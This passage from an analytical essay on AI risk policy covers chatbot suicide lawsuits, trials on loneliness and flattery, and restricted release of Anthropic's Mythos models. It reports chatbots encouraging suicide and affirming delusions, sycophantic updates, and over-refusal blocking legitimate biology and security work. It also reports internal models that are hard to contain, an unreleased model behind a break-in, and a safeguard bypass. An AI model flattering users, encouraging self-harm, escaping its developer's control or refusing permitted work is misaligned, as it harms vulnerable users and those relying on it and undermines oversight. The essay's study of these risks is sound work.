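It is less useful against a sudden shared fault, because a missed cancer may take months to be discovered. Hospitals would need faster signals, such as a jump in the share of patients the AI classifies as safe to send home. They would also need to be able to return to the previous version within hours.

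## Chatbots, reported deaths and slow effects on many users

A conversation with a chatbot leaves a transcript, unlike a missed diagnosis. When someone dies by suicide after weeks of talking to a chatbot, the family can read every message and newspapers can print some of them. Chatbots may also make many people slightly lonelier or more dependent, which nobody could see from a single transcript. Driverless cars and medical AI could reduce an everyday harm while adding a small chance of an unfamiliar one, but chatbots, already a familiar product, may be causing both the shocking deaths and the slow harm.

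### Lawsuits, age limits and crisis protocols

In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters and companions, over the death of her 14-year-old son. Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle several such cases. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI over his suicide that April, and seven more suits in November alleged that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide or delusions.

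OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported in February that a California court had joined a number of these cases into one proceeding and that more were coming. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) covers a Canadian case filed in June. In October Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, announced three more, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. (Anyone thinking about suicide can call or text 988 in the United States, and many other countries have similar lines.)

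A transcript can show that a chatbot encouraged a suicidal user or failed to suggest help, but not what that user would have done without the chatbot.

The companies have nevertheless changed their products. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards could break down in long conversations. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls, including alerts to parents. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI also began sending some conversations that showed acute distress to a model that follows safety guidelines more consistently. Character.AI went further and in November 2025 stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters.

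California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could be misled. They must also have a protocol for conversations about suicide, including referrals to crisis services, and at least every three hours they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. The month he signed the law, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, saying it might end up banning minors from these products altogether.

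Character.AI's age limit is a clear case of withholding AI, and its effect depends on what teenagers do instead. Some may talk to friends, while others may move to a general-purpose assistant or talk to nobody. The limit would protect the last group only if using the chatbot was worse for them than talking to nobody, which the lawsuits cannot establish.

### The deaths a billion users would include anyway

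More than a billion people use AI. If a billion chatbot users die by suicide at the world average rate of about 9 per 100,000 a year, about 90,000 of them will die that way each year even if chatbots have no effect. This estimate is rough because users differ from the world population in age and country. It comes to about 1,700 suicides a week, so if most users open a chatbot at least weekly, well over a thousand people a week would die by suicide within days of using one by coincidence.

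A real effect on that number could go unnoticed, because national suicide rates often move by more than 1% from one year to the next for other reasons. If chatbots raised the rate by 1%, they would cause 900 deaths a year, far more than all the lawsuits describe. If they lowered it by 1%, they would prevent 900 deaths a year, but no one could identify the people saved, just as no one could identify the patients whom a withheld diagnostic system would have saved.

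In a 2024 study by Bethanie Maples and colleagues, 3% of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The study had no comparison group, so these reports, like the lawsuits, can neither prove nor rule out a change in the suicide rate.

The lawsuits still have signal value, because a safeguard that fails after hundreds of messages with one user will probably fail with others who talk to the same model for as long. A company can find and fix that fault without knowing whether it changed the number of suicides.

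### How often users talk about suicide

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. At the 900 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in February 2026, 0.15% is 1.35 million people.

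These numbers describe ChatGPT's users and don't measure its effect on them. OpenAI also warned that small differences in measurement can change the numbers a great deal, because a detector for a rare condition flags many healthy people. If it wrongly flagged 1 user in 2,000, a third of the 0.15% would be false alarms.

OpenAI tested ChatGPT's models on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its automated graders judged 91% of the updated GPT-5's responses acceptable, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared models on such conversations found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, an older model. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so the standard for judging responses is uncertain.

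Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, combined OpenAI's figures with data on chatbot use to separate how many people face a danger from how often it harms them, two trends that news reports mix together. They estimated that Americans had 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Chatbots encouraged the user, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million of these in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of bad responses rose by about two-thirds, while their share fell from 60% to 33%.

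The estimated levels are probably too high. Mengesha and colleagues took the failure rates from OpenAI's tests. OpenAI filled those tests with hard cases and said they do not represent ordinary traffic. Mengesha and colleagues also assumed that other companies' chatbots perform like ChatGPT. The direction of the trend is more credible, though their model gave only a 59% chance that use was growing while harm per conversation was falling.

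Counts of news stories suggest a much steeper rise than counts of individual cases. In one public database of AI incidents, Mengesha and colleagues found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, so a regulator watching only the headlines would see an almost tenfold increase. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

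### Harm without a decisive event

Even a perfect record of deaths would miss harms that don't kill anyone. Accumulative risk builds up through repeated use or many small effects. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (October 2026), Li, Jiang and Liu argued that safety work suffers from "trajectory neglect", meaning that people underestimate harms that depend on a history of use because discussions and tests concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents. Their example is someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each answer may be kind and plausible, but together the answers make it harder for the person to consider other explanations.

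They give three reasons why slow harm is hard to see:

- **Salience.** A catastrophe has a recognizable moment and a dangerous answer can be copied and inspected, but a gradual loss of confidence or independence leaves no such record.
- **Attribution.** If someone grows more isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot may be a cause of the isolation, a response to it, or both.
- **Measurement.** Testing an output is quick and repeatable, whereas studying a change in a person requires choosing an outcome, a starting point and a period, and an average can hide a group that is doing badly.

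*Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve users' well-being, similarly criticizes tests that cover a single session. It adds that families of people harmed by chatbots usually describe weeks of growing reliance, withdrawal and lost sleep, and rarely one catastrophic reply. If so, some of the dramatic cases began as slow harms, and tests of single answers would miss both kinds of harm.

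Li and colleagues do not rank accumulative risks above existential ones. They treat social media as a guide to what researchers should measure, not as proof that chatbots have the same effects. They also accept that a change in a user isn't necessarily a harm, since good advice changes people too. They fear that flattery could draw out private details that a system then uses to manipulate the user, but they do not claim evidence for that full sequence.

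The argument's main weakness is that it gives no indication of how large the neglected harm is. A harm's low visibility is not evidence of its size. It is also doubtful that talk of catastrophe causes the neglect. Headlines about extinction did not consistently lower people's ratings of AI's present harms, and experts ranked overreliance higher when they could choose freely. For chatbots, the lawsuits are more likely to draw attention away from the neglected harm. OpenAI's May 2026 safeguards check for danger that builds up across conversations, but only for suicide, self-harm and harm to others, according to the company's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). However, OpenAI has included emotional reliance in its standard tests since October 2025.

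Long studies also cost money and could delay useful products. Li and colleagues reply that the evidence required should depend on a product's purpose, so a persistent personal adviser needs more evidence than a tool for one task. But people use products in ways their makers did not advertise, so regulators should base the evidence they ask for on what people do with a chatbot. In a survey of 2,028 British adults, a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and most of those had used general-purpose assistants.

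### What the trials found

Chatbots can make people feel better for a while. Li and colleagues cite research in which people felt less lonely just after using an AI companion, and *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reports that structured mental health programmes using chatbots have reduced anxiety. The benefit is harder to find over several weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or social health.

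The largest trial began with the British survey. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), the 2,028 adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. On a 100-point scale, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session and 4 points more by the twentieth. Yet people who used the warm versions reported about 6 points more sadness at the end of conversations and a stronger wish for future AI companionship. The warmth made no detectable difference to their emotional or social health.

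Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which they treated as a sign of dependence. They estimated one additional such person for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. This pattern is an early warning sign rather than a diagnosis. Rising sadness in the last week of a study may partly reflect the study ending. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, and they found that commercial models were moving towards that level of warmth.

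Flattery from a chatbot had a small effect on how people felt about their friends and families. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. By the end, users of the flattering version were less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people and had similar moods.

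The topics, such as ending a friendship, were ones where uncritical agreement could do damage, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use. But in a separate experiment with 500 people, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering chatbot after trying all three. Companies that follow users' preferences will therefore tend to supply flattery.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks, to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations more than the shorter one, and the 14-day group also met more people in person. Two weeks after the break, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Some participants asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise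 have sought from ChatGPT. Emotional state, broader well-being and time spent working did not change significantly.

This is the most direct evidence that ordinary chatbot use makes people lonelier, but it is fragile. Zhao and colleagues recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.3, three times the size of the one they found. In the two-week group, 86% finished, compared with 74% of the others. Participants knew which group they were in. All of them had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent users.

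Small effects matter when many people share them. Suppose a billion people use chatbots, the loneliest tenth are severely lonely at first, loneliness follows a bell curve, and chatbot use raises everyone's loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations. The severely lonely would then make up 11.9% of users, an increase of 19 million people. Given the trial's uncertainty, the increase could be from about 2 million to 37 million, and the true effect could be zero if attrition biased the result.

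Longer studies lack random assignment. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, but only 439 responded to a second survey about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, though people whose lives were getting worse may also have turned to the chatbot more. A four-week trial that Li and colleagues cite illustrates this problem. The chatbot versions that researchers assigned made no significant difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse.

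### Monitoring chatbots as regulators monitor drugs

Drug safety monitoring, which continues after approval, is the natural model for studying such effects. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) proposes extending Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which doctors and patients report suspected side effects of medicines, to mental harm from chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) asks companies to share anonymized records with independent researchers, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm.

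Reports are useful for detecting unusual harms. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzed 185 reports. Delusions of grandeur were 1.7 times as common as paranoid ones, and the chatbot had affirmed the delusions in almost half the cases. Doctors ordinarily see more paranoid delusions, so the pattern may be a sign of chatbot flattery, much as unusual birth defects were a sign of thalidomide. However, people submitted the reports voluntarily, and the researchers agreed only moderately on which cases involved delusions.

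Reports are a poor way to detect an increase in something common, as with heart attacks among people taking the painkiller Vioxx. Loneliness and suicide are both common enough that detecting a change requires a comparison group. The table shows how many people each group would need for a one-year study to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 9 suicides per 100,000.

| Rise in the suicide rate | Extra deaths a year among a billion users | People needed in each group |
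|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90,000 | 260,000 |
| 50% | 45,000 | 870,000 |
| 10% | 9,000 | 18 million |
| 1% | 900 | 1.75 billion |

None of the trials above could have detected even a doubling of the suicide rate. Among 2,028 people, the expected number of suicides in four weeks is about 0.01. Only the companies have enough users, and they could study the people at highest risk. If users flagged by a detector for suicidal intent died by suicide at 50 times the average rate, a study could detect a 10% rise with about 365,000 people in each group. A company introducing a safeguard could give it to a random half of those users first, then compare deaths using official records. Knowingly giving people a worse chatbot would be unethical, but phasing in an unproven safeguard is easier to defend.

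Such a study would link records of people's worst moments to their identities. Li and colleagues warn that monitoring must not become unlimited surveillance, and recommend obtaining consent, collecting as little data as possible and limiting its storage. Independent researchers should hold the linked data, because the companies are defendants in lawsuits the results would affect.

California's law will not supply this evidence, because from July 2027 operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, but not how many people used the product or what happened to them. A rise in referrals could mean more distress, better detection or more users. Regulators face the same problem when makers of driverless cars report crashes without mileage.

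Long studies are also harder to run on chatbots than on drugs. A pill stays the same for decades, but a company may replace a model before a one-year study ends. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by studying features that outlast any one model, as Kirk and colleagues did with warmth and Ibrahim and colleagues did with flattery. As non-users become rarer, researchers will also have to rely more on asking users to stop, which measures the effect of giving up a chatbot rather than of never having used one.

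Sudden faults need faster monitoring than long studies can provide. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter its users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's checks before release included no test for flattery, and users' complaints exposed the problem. Chatbots therefore need the same staged releases and quick reversals as driverless cars and medical AI, while long studies look for harms that these measures miss.

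## Restricting models that could help attackers

OpenAI could withdraw a flattering chatbot update within days, but no company can undo a cyberattack or recall a biological weapon built with its model's help. That strengthens the case for restricting some models before release. But restriction also hinders defenders, who need the same skills. A model that can break into a program can show the program's owner what to repair, and one that has knowledge of viruses can help researchers design vaccines.

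### Who could use the Mythos models

In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced a frontier model called Claude Mythos Preview and declined to sell it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic expected similar models to spread soon, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and wanted defenders to repair the most important software first. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software.

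In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and health care. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by the size of the worst outcome suits a program meant to prevent disasters, but it leaves small organizations until later.

On June 9 Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone could buy Fable 5, which hands risky requests to a weaker model. Mythos 5, which has fewer of these safeguards, went only to a small number of partners. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. It addressed this partly by making Fable 5 refuse many requests that were probably harmless.

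| 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | Eleven partners and more than 40 other organizations |
| Early June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more organizations, in over 15 countries |
| June 9 | Mythos 5 | A small number of existing partners |
| June 12 to 26 | Mythos 5 | Nobody outside Anthropic, because of a government order |
| August | Mythos 5 | Business customers too, but only to scan their own code and receive the results |
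| September | Mythos 5.1 | Vetted American organizations in computer security and the life sciences |
| November | Mythos 5.2 | Security teams and life scientists who apply and pass vetting |

OpenAI also vets security researchers before giving them its more permissive models, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes. By then, organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

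Some people who build these models doubt that vetting is enough. The November 24 Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe anyone can safely release their strongest internal models. These models are reportedly far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the companies can fix the problem, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

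"Many" could mean a few dozen people or most of the staff, so the report is weak evidence of a consensus. It still deserves weight, because employees can see internal tests that outsiders cannot. A break-in that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed in July also supports Anthropic's point. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) recounts OpenAI's finding that an unreleased research model, which it was testing internally with reduced safeguards, was mainly responsible. Withholding a model from the public can prevent misuse by outsiders, but it doesn't prevent harm from a model that its own developer fails to contain.

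### A flaw found before anyone relied on it

The HAWK signature scheme is an example of what defenders can gain from such models. A digital signature lets a computer check that a message or software update comes from its claimed sender. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard meant to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, one researcher working with Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work. A fall from 128 bits to 64, for example, would cut that work by a factor of about 18 billion billion.

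HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Nobody had deployed it, so it didn't have to be replaced. If it had become a standard first, governments and companies might have spent years removing it from their products while attackers forged signatures. The benefit of finding the flaw early is hard to measure, since human reviewers might have found it in time or the standards body might have chosen another scheme.

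The HAWK case is better evidence for the value of the model's skill than for the value of releasing it widely, because Anthropic found the flaw while access was restricted. But one company cannot examine every cryptographic scheme and program that people rely on. Experts without access may miss flaws, and the public will learn of those flaws only if an attacker finds them.

### Whom withholding delays

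Withholding a model delays only the people who cannot get something similar elsewhere. Commey points out that a state agency or a rich criminal group may steal a model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign one, while a small organization defending its own network often cannot. He calls these alternatives substitutes, and he assumes that each group obtains one at a constant rate λ per year. The chance that a member of the group has a substitute within t years is then

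1 − e^(−λt)

His example rates are 0.95 per year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait about 13 and 17 months on average for a substitute. After one year, 1 − e^(−0.95) = 61% of the attackers and 1 − e^(−0.70) = 50% of the defenders would have one even if the model were withheld. Releasing the model gives everyone access, so at that point it makes a difference only for the remaining 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders.

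| Group | Has a substitute after one year | What release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers (λ = 0.95) | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders (λ = 0.70) | 50% | 50 points |
| Casual attackers (λ close to 0) | about 0% | about 100 points |

Release therefore adds more to defenders than to sophisticated attackers if the model is about equally useful to both. This holds until the model is e^(0.95 − 0.70) = 1.28 times as useful to attackers as to defenders. It also depends on attackers finding substitutes faster than defenders do. When Commey sets the substitution rates at 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 3.7 times as much to attackers as to defenders.

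Casual attackers, who would misuse a public model but would not bother to steal one, can reverse the result. Defenders gain 11 points more than sophisticated attackers, but casual attackers gain about 100. If a point of capability does as much good in defenders' hands as it does harm in sophisticated attackers' hands, casual attackers as a group would cancel the defenders' lead by doing just over a ninth as much harm per point. Their gain may be well below 100, however, if cheap public models are already good enough for them, because withholding the best model would then delay them less. Commey cites the UK AI Security Institute's July estimate that a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a model that anyone can download.

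Some losses also cannot be reversed. Commey is mainly concerned with publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which nobody can recall once they have been copied. His results apply only loosely to the choice between Fable and Mythos, because Fable 5 runs on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners control, where the company can switch it off or add safeguards. But switching off a model would not restore stolen records or stop an epidemic, so even a hosted release carries some risk of irreversible harm.

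Commey puts these considerations into a fuller model with four policies:

- controlled access for vetted users only
- early access for chosen defenders, followed by publication of the weights
- immediate publication with default safeguards, which skilled users can remove
- immediate publication with almost no restrictions

With his example values, giving defenders early access does slightly better than publishing with safeguards, and the best head start is 1.72 years. He warns against treating that length as advice because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed.

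He then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Publication with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and almost unrestricted publication in 6.8%. Narrower ranges for the inputs cut the share for controlled access to 7.7%, and wider ones raised it to 32.3%. These percentages are shares of the combinations he tried, not probabilities that a policy is right. He chose all the rates for illustration, and no one has measured them. The UK AI Security Institute found that the leading downloadable models match closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months in 2025. That gap does not show when a given criminal or hospital could use the downloadable models. The developer of one of them, Kimi K3, recommends running it on at least 64 specialized chips.

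The model also treats attackers' and defenders' waits as independent. In practice, one new downloadable AI model could become available to both groups on the same day. Withholding would then stop mattering for either group, and whichever put the new AI model to use faster would have the head start.

### What is known about the harm

There is little doubt about Mythos Preview's hacking ability. Anthropic's May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. It is less certain how much damage a public release would do, because a simulation may lack the monitoring and human responders of a real network. Records of past attacks cannot settle this, since the attackers did not have the model.

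The best public evidence about novices in biology is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial in which 153 participants worked on a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the whole set, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, and the difference was not statistically significant. This counts against the fear that a chatbot could turn anyone into a capable biologist, at least with the models of mid-2025.

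But so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. With about 76 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a more than threefold rise, from 6.6% to about 22%. Hong and colleagues also estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest handicap) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

The participants were also novices, whereas a trained scientist who lacks one skill may be more dangerous. The models were more than a year old by late 2026. Anthropic wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant help. In September it judged that Mythos 5.1 was even more capable, though short of the next risk tier in its safety policy. These are the company's own judgments,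 and it has reasons both to reassure customers and to advertise its models' power. A new trial with current models and trained participants would be the most useful addition to the evidence.

Even a much larger trial would measure only how often people complete tasks, while the decision depends on how often someone would cause an epidemic. Suppose that restricting biology models slows medical research and leads to 1,000 more deaths a year. The restriction is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills 10 million people by more than 0.01 percentage points. The size of that reduction is unknown, and laws that define how much harm counts as catastrophic don't provide an estimate. Caution is better justified here than it was among air travelers in 2001, because a pandemic could kill a large share of a population and one person could start it despite sensible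 safeguards.

### Legitimate work that safeguards refuse

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with filters that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to Opus 5, a weaker model. It knew that most of the people affected would be harmless. Anthropic argued that perfecting the filters first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. If so, the broad block did less harm than a delay would have, since people outside biology could use Fable 5 at once.

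Rare threats make wrong refusals hard to avoid. If one biology question in 100,000 comes from someone planning harm, a filter that stops 99% of those questions and 1% of the others refuses about 1,000 harmless questions for every dangerous one. In Anthropic's tests, an August update reduced biology refusals by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday questions about health and schoolwork. Reducing the wrong refusals in the example by 85% would still leave about 150 for each dangerous question.

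A patient who asks about a lab result loses little when a weaker model answers, but professional biologists lose more because Fable still blocks questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules. Medical research can look like harmful research. Scientists developing captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Blocking medical research can slow drug development and add to the deaths from delayed drugs that critics of the FDA call the "invisible graveyard". Anthropic and the American government have set up a program to give vetted life scientists access to Mythos models. It had enrolled its first participants by September, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The harm to medical research will largely depend on how many researchers the program admits and how quickly.

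Safeguards against cyberattacks can also get in the way of defenders. Fable 5.1 lets users look for software flaws and interrupts security work about 60% less often than Fable 5 did, but several tasks that defenders need still go to weaker models. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, the company's response team wanted AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commercial models refused, apparently because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, a downloadable model that it ran on its own machines. Commey notes that nobody has measured how often such refusals happen or how long they delay a response. Hugging Face recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and preparing a vetted backup model in advance, which does less harm than weakening the safeguards for everyone.

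On June 12 the American government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said that weaker models already on sale could find the same software flaws and that the report revealed no capability unique to Mythos. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Fortune reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, credited two weeks of work with Anthropic to align the model with American interests.

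The report had some signal value, because one gap in a new model's safeguards may mean that there are others. A day or two offline to check for them would have been easy to defend. But if Anthropic is right about what weaker models could do, 18 days of controls achieved little, and for the first two weeks they also cut off the defenders Mythos 5 was meant to serve. Outsiders have mostly Anthropic's account, since the company says the order gave no specific details. The filter Anthropic added afterwards also flags more harmless coding requests than the old one.

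Anthropic and several partners have since begun to draft a common scale for such reports. It would score how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. It would address probability neglect by having scorers judge what a frightening discovery makes possible. Companies that sell the models should not be the only ones scoring the bypasses.

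### Giving defenders a head start

Project Glasswing belongs to a method called defender-first access, in which chosen defenders use a model before attackers can get anything similar. Commey calculates how likely the method is to work. Suppose that defenders put protection in place at a rate μ, that sophisticated attackers find a substitute at a rate λ, and that public release follows after w years. The chance that protection comes first is

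μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)w))

With his example values of 2.5 for μ and 0.95 for λ, a one-year head start succeeds 70% of the time. The real μ may be much lower. As of November 2, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or 12%. If maintainers had known about these flaws for three months on average, that share would imply a μ of about 0.5.

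| Head start | Rate of protection (μ) | Chance that protection comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5 | 70% |
| 1 year | 0.5 | 26% |
| 2 years | 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 year | 1.0 | 44% |

Doubling the speed of repairs helps more than doubling the head start. The estimate of 0.5 is rough, since Anthropic may miss patches that maintainers do not announce, and a patch protects nobody until users install it.

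Large organizations have moved much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser after testing it with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as an earlier model had found in a previous version. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Some reports also overstate the severity of flaws. Garrity (2026) checked the public record about five months into the project in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

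Small organizations were also slow to benefit. Quartz (2026) reports that lawmakers and others objected in May to limits on sharing the partners' findings, and that Anthropic relaxed the limits. Anthropic made a bigger improvement in August (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Business customers can now have Mythos 5 scan their own code and receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but cannot give the model other instructions. This is better than a choice between full access and none, because many more defenders can benefit from the model while few users control it directly.

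The method suits biology less well. A software patch can close a hole before an attacker finds it, but researchers may need months to develop a vaccine and cannot easily prepare one for a pathogen that nobody has made yet. In Commey's terms, μ would be very low, so a head start of a year or two would achieve little. Permanent vetting is easier to justify in biology than in computer security, as long as it admits enough researchers.

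Commey recommends tying public release to concrete progress, such as tested patches and the number of important systems they protect, rather than to a date. For open-source software, that progress depends on people with time to check reports and write patches. Anthropic has committed up to $135 million in credits for its models, along with $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations. Credits can help people write patches faster, but maintainers, many of whom are unpaid, still have to review each one.

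## Numerical limits on rare disasters

Vetting, filters and head starts all lower the chance that an AI model will help to cause a disaster, but they don't determine how low that chance has to be. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear power stations and chemical plants have long set numerical limits for this purpose. A numerical limit can correct for both too much dread and too little. It gives a regulator a reason not to ban a technology merely because its worst failure is frightening, and it still applies after years in which nothing has gone wrong.

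### One failure in a billion flight hours

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, requires failures to be rarer the worse their effects would be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these limits for airliners:

| Class of failure | Typical effects | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
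| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The last figure comes from a target for the whole aircraft. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, an aircraft's systems together should cause less than one accident in 10 million hours. Dividing that limit equally among an assumed 100 failures that could each cause a fatal accident gives each a limit of one in a billion per hour.

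Manufacturers cannot check such a limit by flight testing. By the rule of three, that would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or a thousand years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. Engineers instead calculate the failure rate from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, a rate ten times lower than the limit. But if one failure in 1,000 has a cause that disables both systems, such as a shared software error, they will fail together about once in 100 million hours, a rate ten times higher than the limit.

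The FAA generally considers a purely numerical analysis insufficient because the inputs are so uncertain. As a rule, it also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely the failure seems.

A limit also does not protect against a danger that analysts misclassify. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software acted on readings from a single faulty sensor. Boeing's analysis had not classed a malfunction of that software as catastrophic, so the limit of one in a billion did not apply.

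### Tolerable and acceptable risk in Britain

The aviation limit treats a crash that kills two people like one that kills 400. British regulators set separate limits for the risk to each person and the size of the disaster. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into a planned nuclear power station, asked the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, to publish the risks it considered tolerable. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) set two boundaries for the risk to a member of the public living near a large industrial plant.

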